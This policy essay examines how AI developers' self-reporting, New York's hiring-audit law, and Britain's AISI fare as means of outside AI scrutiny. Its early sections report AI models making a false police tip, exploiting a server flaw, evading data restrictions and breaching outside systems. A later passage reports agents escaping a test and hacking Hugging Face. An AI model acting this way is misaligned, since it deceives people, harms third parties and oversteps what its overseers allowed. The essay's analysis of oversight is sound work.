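Companies' reports about their own mistakes also help in judging self-assessment. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which its models exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and said it notified each agency involved.

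In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out made-up tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched the suspect's description, although the page contained no such description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

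The model sent the tip on 18 July. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny puts that delay at two months. The harm was small because the website had marked the tip as spam and nobody had investigated it. The delay would have mattered far more if detectives had spent those weeks looking for a suspect who did not exist.

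Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the case, which it could probably have kept quiet. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had the tip in their records but did not know about it until the company told them. An outside regulator would not have known either, because only Anthropic had the records that linked the tip to its model. Any system of independent scrutiny will therefore depend on companies monitoring their models and reporting what they find. A legal deadline for reports would achieve little without a duty to monitor, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

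The company also decided what to look for and how serious it was. Its earlier search for a worse kind of incident missed a case. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records that the scan had missed.

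Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a monitor that the company built to block such actions as they happen. After the October cases, it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. These are substantial corrections, and no regulator ordered them. But Anthropic discovered the gap in its first search only in August, while gathering records to share with METR, an outside evaluator that it had chosen to let in.

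## Whether outside checks work without legal powers

When a company lets in an outside evaluator, as Anthropic did with METR, the company sets the terms. By contrast, in July 2023 New York City became the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial AI software. Its Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to score or rank people for jobs and promotions. Each year these employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias by race and gender, and must publish the results on their websites. They must also tell applicants that they use the software.

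The Ada Lovelace Institute studied the law with Data & Society, an American research group. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. The interviews cover only the law's first six months, and some of the researchers had earlier submitted comments on the draft rules.

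### How New York's audit law failed

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected most often. If the software passes 50% of men and 30% of women to the next round, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. Under a convention in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, and the employer has to justify the difference.

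Local Law 144 adopted the ratio without the threshold, so an employer whose software scores 0.6 can publish the figure and keep using the software. The law relied on applicants to avoid such employers, and on employers to protect their reputations by choosing fairer software. Two interviewees doubted that the published figures would let applicants make an informed choice. A rejected applicant could use the audit as evidence in court, but would have to bring the case themselves.

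Auditors also struggled to get data. The city put the duty on employers because the companies that build hiring software are mostly based elsewhere, but those vendors often hold the records an auditor needs. One auditor described having to be "aggressive" with a vendor, and others ran into non-disclosure agreements. One client had no record of applicants' gender and assumed that half were women. Some auditors guessed ethnicity from names, which the rules forbid. The rules also gave little guidance on choosing a sample, so a dishonest auditor "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", one interviewee said.

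Many employers could avoid an audit. After lobbying by vendors and large employers, the law covered only software that replaces or "substantially assists" a human decision. Each employer judges whether its own software qualifies, so two employers using the same product can reach opposite conclusions. An interviewee in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), a policy paper based on the same research, says "There's always a human that ultimately clicks something". The law was also vague about who could be an auditor, and some employers had one of their other departments do the audit and called it independent.

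*Auditing Work* found 19 published audits, five of them from vendors the law did not cover. *Code & conduct* compares a similar total with the city's roughly 200,000 employers. That comparison probably exaggerates the failure, because nobody knows how many of those employers use software within the law's scope. Wright and colleagues (2024) provide a better comparison in *Null Compliance*. They checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. A missing audit still does not prove a breach, since the employer may not use such software. The number of audits also grew, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) counted 116 public audits between July 2023 and early November 2024.

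The institute took the low numbers as proof that the fines, $500 to $1,500 a day, were too small. But a year of fines at the higher rate would total almost $550,000, which few small employers could ignore. More likely, employers did not expect to be fined. Some auditors said clients were waiting to see whether the city would enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 companies and found one breach, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies.

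Employers also had a reason to keep bad results private, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue them for discrimination. Some commissioned an audit and never released it. Breaking the law by not publishing results might therefore carry less legal risk for an employer than complying.

The law did some good by giving auditors a standard test, and several auditors said it had led clients to take up wider checks on their AI. But New York's experience shows that compulsory audits achieve little when auditors cannot demand data, the regulator rarely finds breaches and a bad result has no consequences. There is no comparison with a similar city that relied on voluntary audits, so it is unclear which approach works better.

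### Remedies, and how far a market could supply them

*Code & conduct* proposes a remedy for each of these faults. Companies would have to give auditors the data they need. An oversight body would certify auditors and list them on a public register, like the one for chartered accountants in England and Wales. Firms that help a company prepare for an audit would have a separate role from those that carry it out. Governments would host a central collection of audits with plain-language summaries. Regulators would have the power and staff to inspect companies suspected of avoiding an audit. Software that failed a set test could not go on sale.

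That last proposal would make approval depend on the audit, which is easier to do for hiring software than for a foundation model. The institute accepts that some risks cannot be quantified. It suggests citizens' review boards for those risks, or bans on high-risk systems that nobody can test properly.

A year later the institute's proposals were less demanding. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked how AI assurance could become a profession. The institute produced the paper with the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, and based it on interviews with 15 people who work in or near the field. The paper's seven recommendations cover areas such as skills, certificates, standards and professional ethics, but do not include compulsory audits.

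Politics explains much of the change. Britain and the United States were moving towards deregulation, so the authors expected companies to lose a legal reason to buy assurance and looked for commercial reasons instead. A business buying an AI product may want proof that it works, insurers and investors may want evidence about risk, and consumers may prefer a product that someone has checked. If assurance firms can show clients that testing helps sell their products, the paper argues, "the field may grow rapidly, even without strong regulatory pressure".

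The paper's main example is the three-point seatbelt, which a Volvo engineer designed in 1959. Volvo developed the belt without being told to, waived its patent rights and ran crash tests to show that it worked, and other manufacturers followed. But the law made its use universal. By the paper's own dates, Britain required manufacturers to fit seatbelts from 1965 and drivers to wear them from 1983.

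Groves and colleagues accept that market incentives can help where law is missing, but do not think they can replace it. They cite evidence that demand for third-party assurance has lagged behind supply, warn that companies' priorities can shift in a turbulent economy, and want enforcement for cases where assurance fails. Two interviewees thought companies had too little reason to adopt assurance without regulation and legal liability. The hopeful claims about the market, such as the claim that audited AI performs better, come mostly from people who earn their living from assurance. Many of them suggested their own organisation when asked who should certify the profession.

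The UK government relies more heavily on the market. In its assurance roadmap of September 2025, it promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a group of experts to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. It also wanted to work out what information assessors need from companies. Obtaining that information will probably be harder than listing it, judging by New York, where auditors knew what they needed and their clients were legally required to be audited, but vendors still resisted providing it.

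A large bank that buys hiring software can make access for outside checks a condition of the sale. The applicants the software rejects have no such bargaining power, and neither do the victims of a cyberattack carried out with someone else's model. A market in assurance will therefore work much better for faults that hurt paying customers than for harm to everyone else.

Anthropic did not expect voluntary checks to be enough either. In a 2024 policy paper it argued that the most powerful models needed outside testing, and it expected the law to require this eventually. It wanted a narrow system that placed little burden on smaller companies. It disagreed with the institute mostly about how soon legislation should come and how much it should cover.

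### AISI and access by agreement

AISI is the best test of whether a public body can do this work without legal powers. Around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to let AISI examine their latest models before release. Six months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) cited press reports that three of the four major developers had not done so. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reports that a committee of MPs also found that AISI could not get access to some models. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused. AISI announced its first published test results in its *Fourth progress report* in May 2024, and they were for models already available to the public.

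When AISI did get access, it could usually send a model prompts and read the answers, but could not examine the training data. The institute argued that this made it hard to tell whether a model had dangerous abilities that the prompts had not revealed. It wanted AISI and other regulators to have legal powers to demand models, training data and documents, and to block releases. It argued that a testing regime was not "meaningful" without approval powers in law.

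The later record of the AI Security Institute (AISI) counts against that last claim. AISI reported several pre-release tests, and in 2026 it had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was keeping from general release. In December 2026, its tests supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for cyber risk, the highest level on the company's scale. METR's 2026 review of how OpenAI monitors its own AI found gaps, and OpenAI later widened the monitoring.

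Voluntary scrutiny can confirm bad results as well as good ones, and can lead a company to fix problems. It may also give testers better access in some respects, because a company that trusts a tester may explain how its model works and point out weak spots, while a company under compulsion may hand over only the legal minimum. One New York auditor saw some of this cooperation from clients who had been "frugal" with their data but provided all of it once early results showed a problem.

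But AISI and OpenAI agreed about the cyber risk, so that case did not test what happens when they disagree and AISI cannot legally delay a release. This lack of power matters more because of AISI's good record on access, which makes AISI more likely now to find a serious danger before the public can use the model.

### The White House request

In September 2026 AISI's access to models broke down because the White House asked AI companies to withhold them. Access returned after 17 days. In 2024 the institute had complained about reluctant companies, whereas this interruption began with another government.

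A British statute might have helped a little by making testing a condition of offering a model in Britain. The companies would then have had a legal duty to weigh against the White House's request, and a regulator could have kept any model off the British market until AISI had tested it. *Safety first?* had already suggested using access to a market of nearly 70 million people in this way.

But Parliament cannot overrule the American government, so legal powers would protect Britain less against an uncooperative ally than against an uncooperative company. If the White House had turned its request into a binding order, American companies would have faced two conflicting laws and would probably have obeyed the American one. Britain could have refused to admit the model, but AISI would still have learned nothing about it, and British users would not have been able to use it. New York had a milder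 version of this problem with software vendors outside the city.

The episode also weakens the case for relying on trust between AISI and the companies, because years of good relations did not keep the models available once the US government objected.

### The regulator the institute wants

On 13 July 2026, two months before that interruption, the institute called for a dedicated AI regulator. MLex reports that the regulator would be able to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harm. The institute described AISI's technical capacity as world-class, but said it was disconnected from regulatory action.

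It is useful for a regulator to be able to set conditions on a model's release as well as block it. If test results were worrying but inconclusive, the regulator could limit the release to selected users while testing continued, which would be easier to defend than an outright ban. This partly answers the objection that evaluations are not yet good enough to decide which models go on sale.

The proposal also differs from the 2024 one, which would have given AISI itself the power to block releases. If AISI stayed outside the new regulator, companies might keep speaking to it freely while the regulator gave the orders. But they would probably become more guarded if anything they told AISI could reach the regulator.

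On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a broader case for legislation. It identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of powers to obtain models and to halt their deployment. The institute proposes the same powers. The committee also wants mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, and controls on how companies use models internally before release.

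Controls on internal use matter because a model can do harm before it goes on sale. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee describes how several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets.

The business committee wants to protect voluntary cooperation, which it says has made AISI's work possible. It acknowledges that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside Britain's jurisdiction. It therefore wants an international convention on AI safety as well as domestic law, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure the convention.

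The European Union already combines cooperation with legal powers. Developers can sign its code of practice, completed in July 2025, to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for large-scale risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. The developer still chooses the evaluator, so this is close to a second-party assessment. But the Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer. This is much of what the institute wants for Britain, although models do not need the Commission's approval before release.

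### Where British law stands

Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced models when the business committee reported in November 2026, though pressure for one had grown that autumn. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covered testing by regulators before sale in its review of problems with existing protections. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee wants a new law and an oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain. The letter about Hugging Face asked the minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

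The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced that MPs would compare the protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with what they had heard about companies' safety testing and incident reporting. The bill would mainly protect essential services and their digital suppliers from attack. A regulator with the powers the institute describes would need separate legislation, which the committees can recommend but only Parliament can pass.
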